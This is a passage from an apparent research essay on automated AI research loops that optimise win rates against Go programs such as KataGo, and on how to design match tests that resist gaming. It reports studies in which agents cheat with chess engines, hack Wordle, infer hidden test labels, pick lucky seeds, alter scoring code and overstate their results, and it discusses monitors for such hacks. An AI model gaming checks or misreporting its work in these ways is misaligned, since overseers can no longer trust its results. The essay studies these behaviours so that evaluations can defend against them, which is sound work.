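This is a much better case for win rates than the Gomoku experiment. The agents had no required method to bypass, and they couldn't memorise the test because its maps and seeds were unseen. In 30 of 292 trials of the dungeon game, the agent still read the game's source code, which the instructions discouraged, but the programs from those trials did no better than the others.

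But the built-in opponents were the same during development and testing, so the programs may have learned to beat only those opponents. Huang and Xiao tested some of the programs on other settings. Astra's best program for the highest StarCraft level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, but its programs for a lower level, Elite, won at most one of six games at the highest. In Civilization, Astra's programs won 74% of decided games on seven other settings, compared with 100% on the setting they were written for. Their win rate fell mainly in games with a second opponent. These tests varied the difficulty and the number of opponents, but every opponent was still built in, so the tests don't show how the programs would do against people or programs from elsewhere.

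The agents also tended to overrate their finished work. In the dungeon game, Huang and Xiao could compare 21 final claims about a program's success rate with its test result, and 18 were too high. In 65 of the 91 sessions that the agent chose to end, its last round of testing used only seeds it had tried before.

To test whether reusing seeds did harm, the researchers paused sessions of the dungeon game and continued each one twice, changing only whether the agent's checks used the old seeds or new ones. Nine of the twelve pairs started with Fable 5 finished, and in all nine it wrote the better program with new seeds, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Two other models showed no clear benefit. One was already close to a perfect score, and the other often ignored the checks.

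The Fable 5 result suggests that a loop can lose real performance just by repeatedly checking its work on the same games. Fresh random seeds would help with this in a research loop with one reference opponent, but the opponent would still have the same weaknesses.

### Using a stronger player's moves

An agent that has to win a game itself, instead of writing a program to win it, may get outside help. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The agents had to win a game of chess or Go against another language model, starting from a favourable position. Their workspace contained a clue to a game engine, a program that could choose strong moves for them. The instructions didn't mention the engine, but they implied that the agents should choose their own moves.

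Phan and colleagues counted as cheating any attempt to use the engine, even if it failed, but not simply coming across the clue. The table compares the cheating rates in these games with the average over ten kinds of task, which also include mathematics, writing and coding.

| Agent | Chess and Go | Average of ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
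| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Agents differ widely in how often they cheat, and an agent's behaviour in one setting is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but had one of the highest average cheating rates. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50% of games with its developer's software and in 94% with a general-purpose alternative, while the same change lowered Kimi K3's rate from 31% to 14%.

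The wording of the task also had a strong effect. In an earlier chess test, Dean Valentine asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players" instead, cheating fell sharply. They consider the original wording unclear about whether engines are allowed, and an agent that uses one to beat the best algorithms may believe it is doing what the user wants. An instruction to raise a win rate against KataGo is just as unclear unless it specifies what kind of program the researcher wants and what help the agent may use.

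Across the benchmark, telling agents "Don't cheat!" or asking for their own work could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when asked for its own work. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others.

These percentages come from single games in which Phan and colleagues had planted an opportunity to cheat, so they don't carry over to a research loop that runs for weeks. A rate of zero is also limited evidence of honesty, since it shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities in this test.

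An agent has more time to find a shortcut in a longer run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. The models could remember earlier games, and the environment contained an illegitimate way to find the word. Three models used it. They often played several games before their first hack, and almost always hacked again after that. Two other models never used it. A research loop may give an agent hundreds of attempts and a full record of what worked, so a short trial run without hacking is weak evidence of what the agent will do later.

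### Research loops with other scores

Few published experiments give a research agent a win rate as its main target, but many use other automatic scores. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models once on each of 38 tasks. The instructions set a passing score as the goal and did not tell the models to hack. The models hacked in 105 of the 646 sessions (about 16%), and every model hacked at least three tasks. The rate was 30.5% on tasks built around a research pipeline and 2.9% on more task-specific ones. A project that trains a Go program, runs matches and processes the results is probably more like the research-pipeline tasks.

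Careful preparation by the evaluators may not be enough to prevent this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a problem in AI safety, namely how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here *a* is the accuracy of the strong model trained by the new method, *w* is the weak model's accuracy, and *s* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents took five days to reach 0.97 and cost about $18,000.

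Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to hacking. They kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspace, removed patterns that gave answers away, and scored submissions on a separate server. The agents found ways around these precautions that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one.
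- On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, although the point was to learn from the weak model's labels.
- They tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest result.
- They worked out some of the hidden test labels from the scores that the server returned.

When Wen and colleagues blocked one hack, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents submitted more carefully but still used the same hacks. The score of 0.97 comes from the chat task, which was the hardest to hack, but it may be somewhat inflated because the agents could submit to the test set without limit.

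Two of these hacks have close counterparts in a Go match. Picking the luckiest seed is like picking the luckiest of many 104-game matches, and running the coding answers is like writing a search program when the assignment is to train a network. Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because those questions followed the same patterns that the shortcuts relied on.

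Selecting agents for better research does not necessarily make them hack more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite another agent's code. The code controls how a language model searches for solutions, what it remembers and how it checks its work, while the model itself stays the same. After each rewrite, the new agent worked on a set of AI engineering tasks, and the rewrite was kept if the agent's solutions scored better on data the agent had not seen. In eight days this loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

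Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on a kind of task the loop had not used. The agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and could measure each piece's speed only in isolation. The researchers inserted the faster code into programs that train neural networks and counted a hack if less than half the speedup remained or if the code crashed. The first agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, one from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final one in 32%. Srikanth and colleagues' own agent, which people had developed over two years, also hacked in 39%.

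With 38 cases, these rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 hacks. The fall from the first agent to the last is fairly large, but the final agent had only about three fewer hacks than the human-designed one. The definition of hacking also includes cases where an agent honestly writes code for the isolated test without knowing that it will fail elsewhere, so the measure is closer to a test for exploits than to a count of deliberate cheating.

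The cause of the improvement is unclear because Srikanth and colleagues did not test the changes separately. The final agent's code includes reminders that hidden data will determine the model's score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise, which may have helped. Choosing rewrites by hidden scores may also have favoured such habits. The equivalent for win rates would be to let an agent develop its program against some opponents and decide whether to keep it based on its results against others.

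The final agent also worked around a fault in one scoring script, which failed every test case if any one of them crashed. Srikanth and colleagues count this as a repair, and it seems to have been one, but the agent still changed how its own scoring ran. Repairs and tampering can both raise the score, so a person has to look at such a change to tell which it is.

Research agents' records are long, which makes it hard to check what an agent did by reading everything. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 169 research-agent runs that contained reward hacking and asked language models to find the commands responsible. The median run had 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were not part of a hack. Because every run contained a hack,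 these figures don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag a run without one.

Only 41 of the 169 runs contain hacks that agents committed on their own. For the other 128, a language model inserted hacks into records of honest runs, because it was hard to collect many different kinds of natural hacks. The hacks include changing the scoring code, leaving out bad results and swapping the required model for an easier one, all of which have counterparts in a Go match.

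In preliminary experiments, Li, Jin and colleagues found that agents "rarely hacked" when the instructions explicitly forbade it. That is more encouraging than the Gomoku developer's experience, but the developer had told the agent which method to use rather than telling it not to hack, and the models and tasks were also different. A prohibition is easy to add, so a research loop should include one, but Phan and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it.

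### Would a win rate have found the scaling laws?

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel argued that an agent's win rate could miss the most valuable research even if the agent follows its instructions, leaves the match software alone and produces a stronger program. His example was the work on scaling laws, which showed that language models' performance improves predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The finding changed how companies build these models, but Patel said that no automatic procedure in 2015 would have distinguished the scaling-laws paper from one that contained "just another random plot".

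An agent might train twenty small Go networks to measure how strength grows with size. Those networks might lose every game to KataGo, and a loop that kept only changes that raised the win rate would then discard the experiment.

In a smaller example from Huang and Xiao's Civilization sessions, one agent noticed that its new settlers kept disappearing. It blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which didn't help. It then found in a log that the game was disbanding the settlers for lack of food, changed its building rule, and confirmed in a replay that a settler survived. This was sound research, but the finished program won only 2 of 16 games. That win rate accurately measured how well the program played, but it didn't reflect the agent's discovery.

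Win rates are better at exposing work that looks impressive but achieves nothing. Another agent in the same study spent about 190 hours on Civilization and played some 300 versions of its program. The final version lost all 16 test games, while two other sessions with the same model and setting produced programs that won 12 and 16. Someone who judged these sessions by the amount of research in them might have picked the one whose program lost every game.

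Jang's proposal to score an agent's forecasts partly addresses the objection, because discovering a scaling law would improve the forecasts. But somebody must first decide that the relationship between computing power and strength is worth predicting, and in Patel's example nobody yet knows that it matters.

Current agents might also find the forecasts hard to make. The agents' final claims in Huang and Xiao's dungeon game were a kind of forecast, and most were too optimistic. But those agents had no reward for accuracy, and might have done better with one.

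His other reply was that working on games may train the researcher. DeepMind began with games, and its researchers went on to build language models. Jang presumed that what they had learned about coding, research and managing projects helped them, and he saw no reason AI researchers wouldn't benefit from games in the same way. He called this a "non-rigorous argument". Patel pointed out that until recently people had blamed Google's slow progress in language models on its attachment to older approaches, so experience with games might also have held it back. Jang agreed that the question was still open.

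Another weakness of the comparison with DeepMind is that its researchers did much more than raise win rates. They chose which games to study, wrote papers, argued with colleagues and dropped projects that were going nowhere. If they became better researchers, those activities may have been the reason. Jang's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 suggests that an agent might not get the same practice from raising a win rate. The models were good at raising a metric and running experiments, but poor at choosing the next experiment or noticing that a whole line of work made no sense. He thought newer models might change this.

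A finding may not last even within Go. Jang suspects that some of the techniques that made KataGo's training efficient matter less on today's faster chips.

Wen and colleagues took two methods that their agents had developed on chat data and tested them on mathematics and coding. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. The researchers also tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They think they may not have adapted the method well enough.

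Srikanth and colleagues' results are more relevant to research skill. Their loop selected agents on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of other AI agents. The final agent did better than the first on four new benchmarks. Three involved work similar to the selection tasks, but the fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of them. On that task, the final agent's average gain in forecasting skill was 0.79, compared with 0.26 for the first agent and 0.40 for a human-designed agent. Each agent made only three attempts, but the final agent's results barely varied, while the other two agents' results varied widely.

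So better ways of organising research can carry over to an unfamiliar subject. This supports part of Jang's argument, but the agents had improved on a varied set of engineering tasks, and none of the tests measured transfer from games. Jang hopes for transfer between less similar subjects, from one board game to robotics or drug discovery. A direct test would train one agent on Go research and another on different research tasks with equal computing power, then compare both with an untrained agent on a problem new to all three.

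## How easily would a research loop find an exploit?

No published experiment seems to have run a research loop against KataGo until it found an exploit, so any estimate has to combine measurements from other settings with calculation. The chance of a false win is easiest to calculate for a lucky match, because it requires no knowledge of the opponent.

### Lucky matches

If a candidate with a true win rate of *p* plays *n* games, the typical gap between its measured and true win rates is the standard error:

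SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In an even match of 400 games, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points. If a loop tests 100 candidates, each exactly as strong as the reference opponent, the best one should score about 56%, because the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. Under the Elo formula, that is an apparent lead of 44 points, but the same candidate would score about 50% in new games.

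The loop would also appear to make steady progress. Among equally strong candidates, the *t*-th has a 1/t chance of setting a new record, so 100 candidates should set about five records, counting the first. A researcher watching the best score would therefore see about four false improvements.

A general limit on this kind of error comes from Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* If σ is the standard error and *I* measures how much the choice of a result depends on the noise in the results, then

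average overestimate ≤ σ√(2I)

If a researcher picks a candidate before seeing any scores, *I* is zero and there is no bias. For picking the best of *m* equal candidates, *I* is ln m, which limits the bias to 7.6 points here, a little above the 6.3 expected. The formula also covers messier procedures, such as an agent that uses its results to decide what to test next.

Even when candidates really differ in strength, the top scorer's margin above the average can be mostly luck. Suppose that the true win rates of 100 candidates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one point. With 400 games each, the top scorer should score 56.8%, but its true win rate would average only 50.9%. With 10,000 games each, it should score 52.8%, and its true win rate would average 52.2%.

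### Reusing the same games

These calculations assume that every candidate plays new games. If a researcher instead fixes the openings and random seeds so that all candidates face the same test, the same chance events recur in each evaluation, and an agent can learn them.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores. The paper's attack submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that scored above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the false gain is proportional to √(k/n).

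The same attack could work on a Go match. Suppose there are 400 fixed openings, the reference always plays the same replies, and exactly one of two playing styles wins from each opening. The attack would then reach a calculated win rate of about 61% after 100 scores and 81% after 1,000, without the player getting better at Go. Picking the highest scorer among 1,000 equally skilled candidates would give only 58%.

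Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Applied to win rates, the reported best after candidate *t* is

B_t = W_t, rounded to a multiple of η, if W_t > B_(t−1) + η
B_t = B_(t−1) otherwise

where W_t is the candidate's measured win rate and η is the margin. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) justifies this by what it calls the leaderboard principle, that a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best. The attack gets little to work with, because each new record makes the next one harder to set.

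In a test with 4,000 hidden answers, the attack badly inflated the score on a standard leaderboard but caused only a small error on the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed, so the Ladder does little harm to honest participants.

Their mathematical guarantee is less useful for a short match. The error it allows grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but for 100 candidates and 400 games it still allows an error of about 45 percentage points, even with the best choice of margin. Parallel agents weaken the guarantee further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the Ladder's test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten agents that share their results but each have their own Ladder are equivalent to one participant with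 ten accounts.

Playing fresh games is simpler, since luck in one match doesn't carry over to the next. Neither remedy protects against exploits, though.

### How much a score reveals

To find an unknown exploit, a loop needs information about its opponent. A match of 400 games can end with anything from 0 to 400 wins, so its score carries at most log₂ 401, or about 8.6 bits. Most of that is noise. If candidates' true win rates vary by about one percentage point, the score carries only a tenth of a bit of information about which candidate is better.

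*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews results showing that limiting what earlier analyses reveal limits the bias in later ones. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) describes a similar guarantee for procedures with short outputs. These results concern overfitting to a fixed set of data. That a less informative score also makes exploits harder to find is an inference, though a natural one.

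An adversarial policy learns from far more than scores. A Go player has up to 362 choices per turn, including a pass, so one KataGo move can carry up to 8.5 bits of information, almost as much as the score of a whole 400-game match. If KataGo makes 125 moves a game, the records of all 400 games could carry up to 425,000 bits. The actual figure is much lower because many of a strong player's moves are predictable.

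| What the agent gets | Upper limit for 400 games | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 8.6 bits | Kumar and colleagues' Core War search fitted warriors to one target using scores alone |
| Full game records | 425,000 bits | Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying an adversary's games |
| A copy of the opponent | None, since the agent can play more games | Wang and colleagues' adversary won 97.3% after about a million training games |

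With only the score, a loop would probably struggle to discover the ring attack. The attack takes more than a hundred moves, and a program that builds half a ring still loses, so partial progress doesn't raise the score. Wang and colleagues' adversary could also learn from individual positions and weaker victims.

Simpler weaknesses are easier to find by accident. Edge, a program Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, won almost half its games as White against the unpatched KataGo. None of their hand-written programs did well against the version that could not pass early, so Edge presumably won because KataGo passed too soon.

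Game records help most when they contain a successful attack, as Pelrine's did. An ordinary research loop's records would mostly show ordinary games. Withholding the records would make exploits harder to find, but would also make research harder, because an agent needs to see how its program loses in order to fix it.

A copy of the opponent is the most useful thing an attacker can have, and often the hardest to withhold. KataGo's website offers a public download of the network that AutoGo played against. Researchers could cut off the agent's internet access or use a private opponent, but Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an attack on a public program and use it against a private one.

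### Exploits that are already public

The strongest objection to this reassurance is that bit counts limit only what an agent can learn from a match, and the agent may already know an exploit from its training. The ring attack is public, along with its code and sample games, and a language model trained on web text has probably come across it.

If one of a loop's 100 ideas is an exploit, picking it out takes only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of feedback, so even a loop that sees only scores could find it by testing each idea. An exploit that wins 97% of games would stand out after about ten games, since an evenly matched candidate wins ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries.

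The agent would still have to turn the idea into a working program. Pelrine adapts his rings to the opponent's replies, which is hard to write as fixed rules. It would probably be easier to run the published training code against a copy of the reference opponent. The agent wouldn't have to invent anything, but it would still need compute.

### What exploits and real strength cost

A loop that keeps whatever raises its score should tend towards either an exploit or real strength, depending on which takes less compute to reach. This is an inference from how such loops select, but published figures give some idea of which takes less. The table lists these figures, from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues, in days of work by one V100 chip.

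| Training | GPU-days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passing attack | 20 | 99.9% against KataGo without search |
| Ring attack from scratch | 2,223 | 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits |
| Ring attack adapted to the May 2024 KataGo | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Early KataGo from scratch | 513 | Beat the superhuman program ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo from December 2023 to May 2024 | 8,029 | A stronger KataGo network |

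If the reference were as strong as ELF OpenGo, training a better player would take less compute than developing a ring attack from scratch. Against one of the strongest programs available, the attack would take less. Improving KataGo between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 27 times as much compute as adapting an existing ring attack to the improved network.

The attack on Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows how much the starting point matters. Including the earlier training of the adversary it started from, the attack took 2,632 GPU-days, 4.7 times as much as training the transformer. But that adversary already existed, and adapting it took less compute than training one from scratch.

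AutoGo suggests that real strength may now take even less compute to reach. Its provisional 3,000 GPU-hours is 125 GPU-days, although Jang used newer chips. If each does the work of three or four V100s, the total is equivalent to 375 to 500 V100-days, which is much less than the original ring attack took but more than adapting one takes. This comparison is rough because AutoGo's match report has gaps.

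If the match doesn't limit the candidate's computing power, an even easier way to win is to search more. KataGo's estimate of 150 to 250 Elo points per doubling of speed implies that a copy of the reference with twice the visits would win 70–81% of games, about as many as AutoGo did. A copy with 6 to 18 times the visits would match the ring adversary's 97.3%, though the true multiple is probably higher because extra search helps less at high visits. These wins would come from stronger play, but the agent would not have discovered anything.

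Improving the candidate's real strength is therefore likely to be easier than finding an exploit when the reference is weak, when the agent may reuse known methods, or when the candidate still has obvious faults. New projects usually have many such faults, and fixing them raises the win rate quickly. The incentive to exploit the reference should grow as the candidate catches up with it and real gains become harder. A strong candidate could also add an exploit to its ordinary play, as Pelrine does, and its win rate would then overstate a real improvement.

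### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Playing more games would correct only some of these errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways a measure can diverge from its goal into four kinds, which makes it easier to match each error to a remedy.

**Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises it. In the log-odds notation used for cycles, a measured result is

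L_ij = (r_i − r_j) + C_ij + sampling error

so the winning candidate tends to be strong, well matched against this opponent and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the earlier example, the correction turns a score of 56.8% into an estimate of 50.9%. More games shrink the sampling error but not C_ij, which researchers can estimate only by adding other opponents.

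**Extremal.** A relationship that holds among ordinary candidates can break down at extreme scores. Among programs that try to play well, a higher win rate against KataGo usually means a stronger player, but the player that won 97.3% of its games played at novice level. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the size of this effect depends on how often there are large gaps between the measure and the goal. The effect is weak if the gaps follow a bell curve, but if very large gaps are common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

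Exploits are gaps of the second type, rare but very large. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit that wins 97% of games. A loop that tests 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a loop that tests 1,000 has a 63% chance. A loop that finds one will keep it over any candidate without an exploit that is about as strong as the reference. In a 2026 preprint, Accornero argues that a loop that keeps or reverts edits based on a single number cannot detect such gains.

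A **causal** failure occurs when someone raises a measure without improving what it is meant to track, as when a teacher raises students' grades instead of teaching them more. Cutting the reference opponent's visits or altering the scoring code can inflate a win rate this way. Playing more games would make the inflated win rate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

In the **adversarial** case, another agent's aims can turn the measure against the person using it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of British authorities in India paying for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money, though the story may be untrue. A research agent rewarded for its win rate has a similar incentive to look for exploits or tamper with the match. This is more dangerous than blind selection because the agent can read about its opponent and deliberately work towards a large exploit.

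### Lessons from over-optimised reward models

The best measurements of Goodhart effects come from reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers train language models to score well on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, so that researchers could compare the score being optimised with the one that mattered. If *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, the gold score follows

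R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods with no separate reward model. The "win rates" in that work are GPT-4's judgements of which answer is better, so they have little in common with the results of a game.

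The amount of preference data also matters, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√(min{ln M, K})

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the distance the language model may move from its starting point, which is the square of *d*. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the data limit by only about 41%. The formula fitted the results closely, and Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons.

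That part carries over well to win rates. A loop that tests many candidates also picks from noisy results, so its gains from selection alone should grow slowly. Beyond some point, measuring candidates more accurately will help more than testing more of them.

The decline after the peak carries over less directly. A reward model misjudges answers because it learned from limited data, whereas Tromp-Taylor scoring makes no such mistakes about who won. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robots' work, argues that rule-based checks can give strong guarantees, but only if the rules represent the task. Counting wins against KataGo only partly represents playing well.

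Like a reward model, KataGo is a learned network with exploitable mistakes. More preference data can correct a reward model, but playing more games against a fixed KataGo only gives a more precise estimate of how often the candidate beats it. Using a better opponent, or several different ones, would be closer to improving a reward model's data.

The smooth curve is the part least likely to carry over. With a reward model, a developer can estimate where the peak lies and stop there. But the original ring adversary improved suddenly after a long plateau, so a loop's early results might give no warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also cautions that its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and that its laws may break down for models capable of them.

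## Which match tests are harder to game?

A loop's own scores may not show that it has found an exploit, so evaluators need results from games that the loop has not been optimizing for. Several kinds of test can supply these results, but each blocks only some of the four ways to inflate a win rate: exploiting the opponent, tampering with the match, bypassing the intended method and selecting lucky results.

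### Hidden opponents

The simplest test is a match against an opponent the agent has never encountered. The evaluator keeps the opponent on a separate machine until the agent has submitted its final candidate. The candidate then plays the opponent in one match from new openings, and only the researchers see the result.

A new match against a different program catches exploits that work on only one program. The ring adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, so one match against it would have exposed the exploit. A lucky earlier score doesn't help, because the candidate has to play new games. But a lightly altered copy of KataGo would pass easily.

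The protection weakens with repeated use. Suppose a worthless candidate has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the loop submits 20 such candidates and receives each result, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Evaluators can set a stricter pass mark. They can also retire the opponent after one match, but only a few teams have released strong Go programs, so replacements soon run out.

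Those programs also share weaknesses. Pelrine's ring attack beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem that modern programs "uniformly all fail". A candidate that exploits a shared weakness will beat the hidden program as well as the known one.

### Varied pools and Nash averaging

An evaluator with several opponents has to decide how much each one counts. In a plain average, copies of one opponent can dominate, as the eight extra copies of B did in the earlier example. A research loop constantly produces near-copies because it saves many versions of its own program. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) simulated eight players and found that adding eight copies generally made the rankings of the original players less accurate.

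Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes this effect. The evaluator fills in the table of log-odds L and finds its Nash equilibrium *p*, taking the most even mixture if there are several. A player's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture:

n_i = Σ_j L_ij p_j

In the 70% cycle, the mixture gives each player a third of the weight, and all three ratings are zero. After the eight copies of B join, the nine versions of B split its third equally, getting 1/27 each. A and C keep their thirds, and every rating stays at zero. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that evaluators can therefore include all their data without first removing duplicates.

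Nash averaging does much less against exploits. Suppose the pool contains only the ring adversary, KataGo and a novice. The adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games, KataGo beats the novice just as often, and the novice beats the adversary just as often. The cycle is balanced, so all three get a rating of zero. This stops the adversary from ranking above KataGo, but it also leaves KataGo tied with the novice. Adding a strong program that narrowly loses to KataGo and beats the other two pushes the novice's rating below zero. The adversary still ties with KataGo for first place, because it beats the strongest player and so stays in the mixture.

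If the pool has no cycles, Nash averaging gives all the weight to the best player. When that player is KataGo, this reduces to the original test, a win rate against KataGo. A small change in results can also change the weights sharply. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a player has almost half the weight when it narrowly beats a rival, but none when the rival narrowly beats it. In a match of a few hundred games, chance could decide which of the two wins more games.

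*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that evaluators can't give important tasks more weight if they use a method that copies don't affect. It also notes that copies can distort another method by Balduzzi and colleagues, which adds numbers to Elo ratings to represent cycles. However, that method predicted the right winner in all three pairings of the AlphaGo and Zen cycle, while ordinary Elo got two wrong.

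Equilibrium ratings look more useful for deciding what a loop should work on next. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever model would get the highest rating. The models specialised in the skill that the test questions covered most often when rated by Elo, but kept a wider range of skills under equilibrium ratings. For promotion decisions, a table of separate results against each opponent is safer than either rating because it shows when a model has made a large gain against only one opponent.

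### Adding opponents as the loop improves

A fixed pool gives the loop unlimited time to learn its weaknesses. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps adding opponents instead:

1. Play every pair in the pool and record the results.
2. Compute a mixture of the players, such as a Nash equilibrium.
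3. Train a new player to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new player to the pool and start again.

Suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The best response is paper. In a pool of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play only paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and no response can beat that on average. A loop that trained only against its latest winner would keep cycling through the three moves.

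Because the pool keeps its old members, an exploit against one of them gains little unless it also works on the rest of the mixture. The number of games needed grows quickly with the size of the pool. A pool of 50 programs has 1,225 pairings, which takes 490,000 games at 400 per pairing. In the worst case, PSRO has to list every strategy in the game before it finds an equilibrium. Players trained against an equilibrium may also cope badly with opponents outside it, so Lanctot and colleagues give every member of the pool a minimum share of the games. AlphaStar's league used exploiters to address the same problem.

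In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the training step with a language model that writes a program, which brings the method closer to an AI research loop. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules and, in most versions, the code or a description of the current opponents. The game was 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player can gain by spotting patterns in the opponent's choices. Hennes and colleagues tested the resulting players against 43 programs from outside the training pool, mostly from old competitions. The figures are throws won minus throws lost per game.

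| How the players were produced | Average result | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no information on opponents | +135 | 614 |
| One attempt, with descriptions of opponents | +130 | 67 |
| Repeated revision, with opponents' code | +160 | 38 |
| Evolutionary search over programs | +51 | 25 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |

The top two rows have nearly the same average, but one set of players has a weakness nine times as large as the other's. An evaluator who reported only the average over the pool would miss this difference. Hennes and colleagues also suspect that the model overfits when its prompt contains only one opponent.

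The worst result against 43 known programs is still only a lower bound on exploitability. The model's training data also probably included rock-paper-scissors strategies, and the method's performance in games as complex as Go is unknown. If the research agent writes its own opponents, it could write ones that recognise its candidate and lose to it. A separate process should therefore create the opponents, and the final test should include some from outside the pool.

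### Attacking each promoted candidate

Evaluators can also turn the attack around and train an adversary against the candidate. *Approximate Exploitability* treats this as a general measurement, with a learned best response in place of the exact one, which is too expensive to compute in large games. The evaluator freezes the candidate, trains an attacker for a fixed amount of compute, chooses the best version of the attacker and then plays new games with it. In a symmetric match, if the attacker's true win rate is *W*,

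exploitability ≥ W − 1/2

An attacker that wins 240 of 400 new games has a true win rate of at least about 55%, so the candidate's exploitability is at least 5 percentage points. New games are needed because the attacker's best score during training is partly luck, and using it could make the lower bound too high.

This test would quickly expose a candidate like the ring adversary. Its main problem is that KataGo would fail it too, so a strict limit on exploitability would reject excellent players. Evaluators can compare candidates only if they have faced attacks of similar strength. Even then the comparison is uncertain, because a failed attack might have succeeded if it had continued.

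A full attack can take thousands of GPU-days, so a loop could run one only on candidates it is about to promote. A match against a much weaker program takes almost no compute and catches the most extreme exploits. A player that beats KataGo should also beat an amateur nearly every time, but the ring adversary would not.

### Perfect solvers

A match can be easy to game even when the opponent is a perfect solver, a program that can work out the result of any position under best play by both sides. No player can average more than that result against a solver, so the solver has no weakness in the usual sense.

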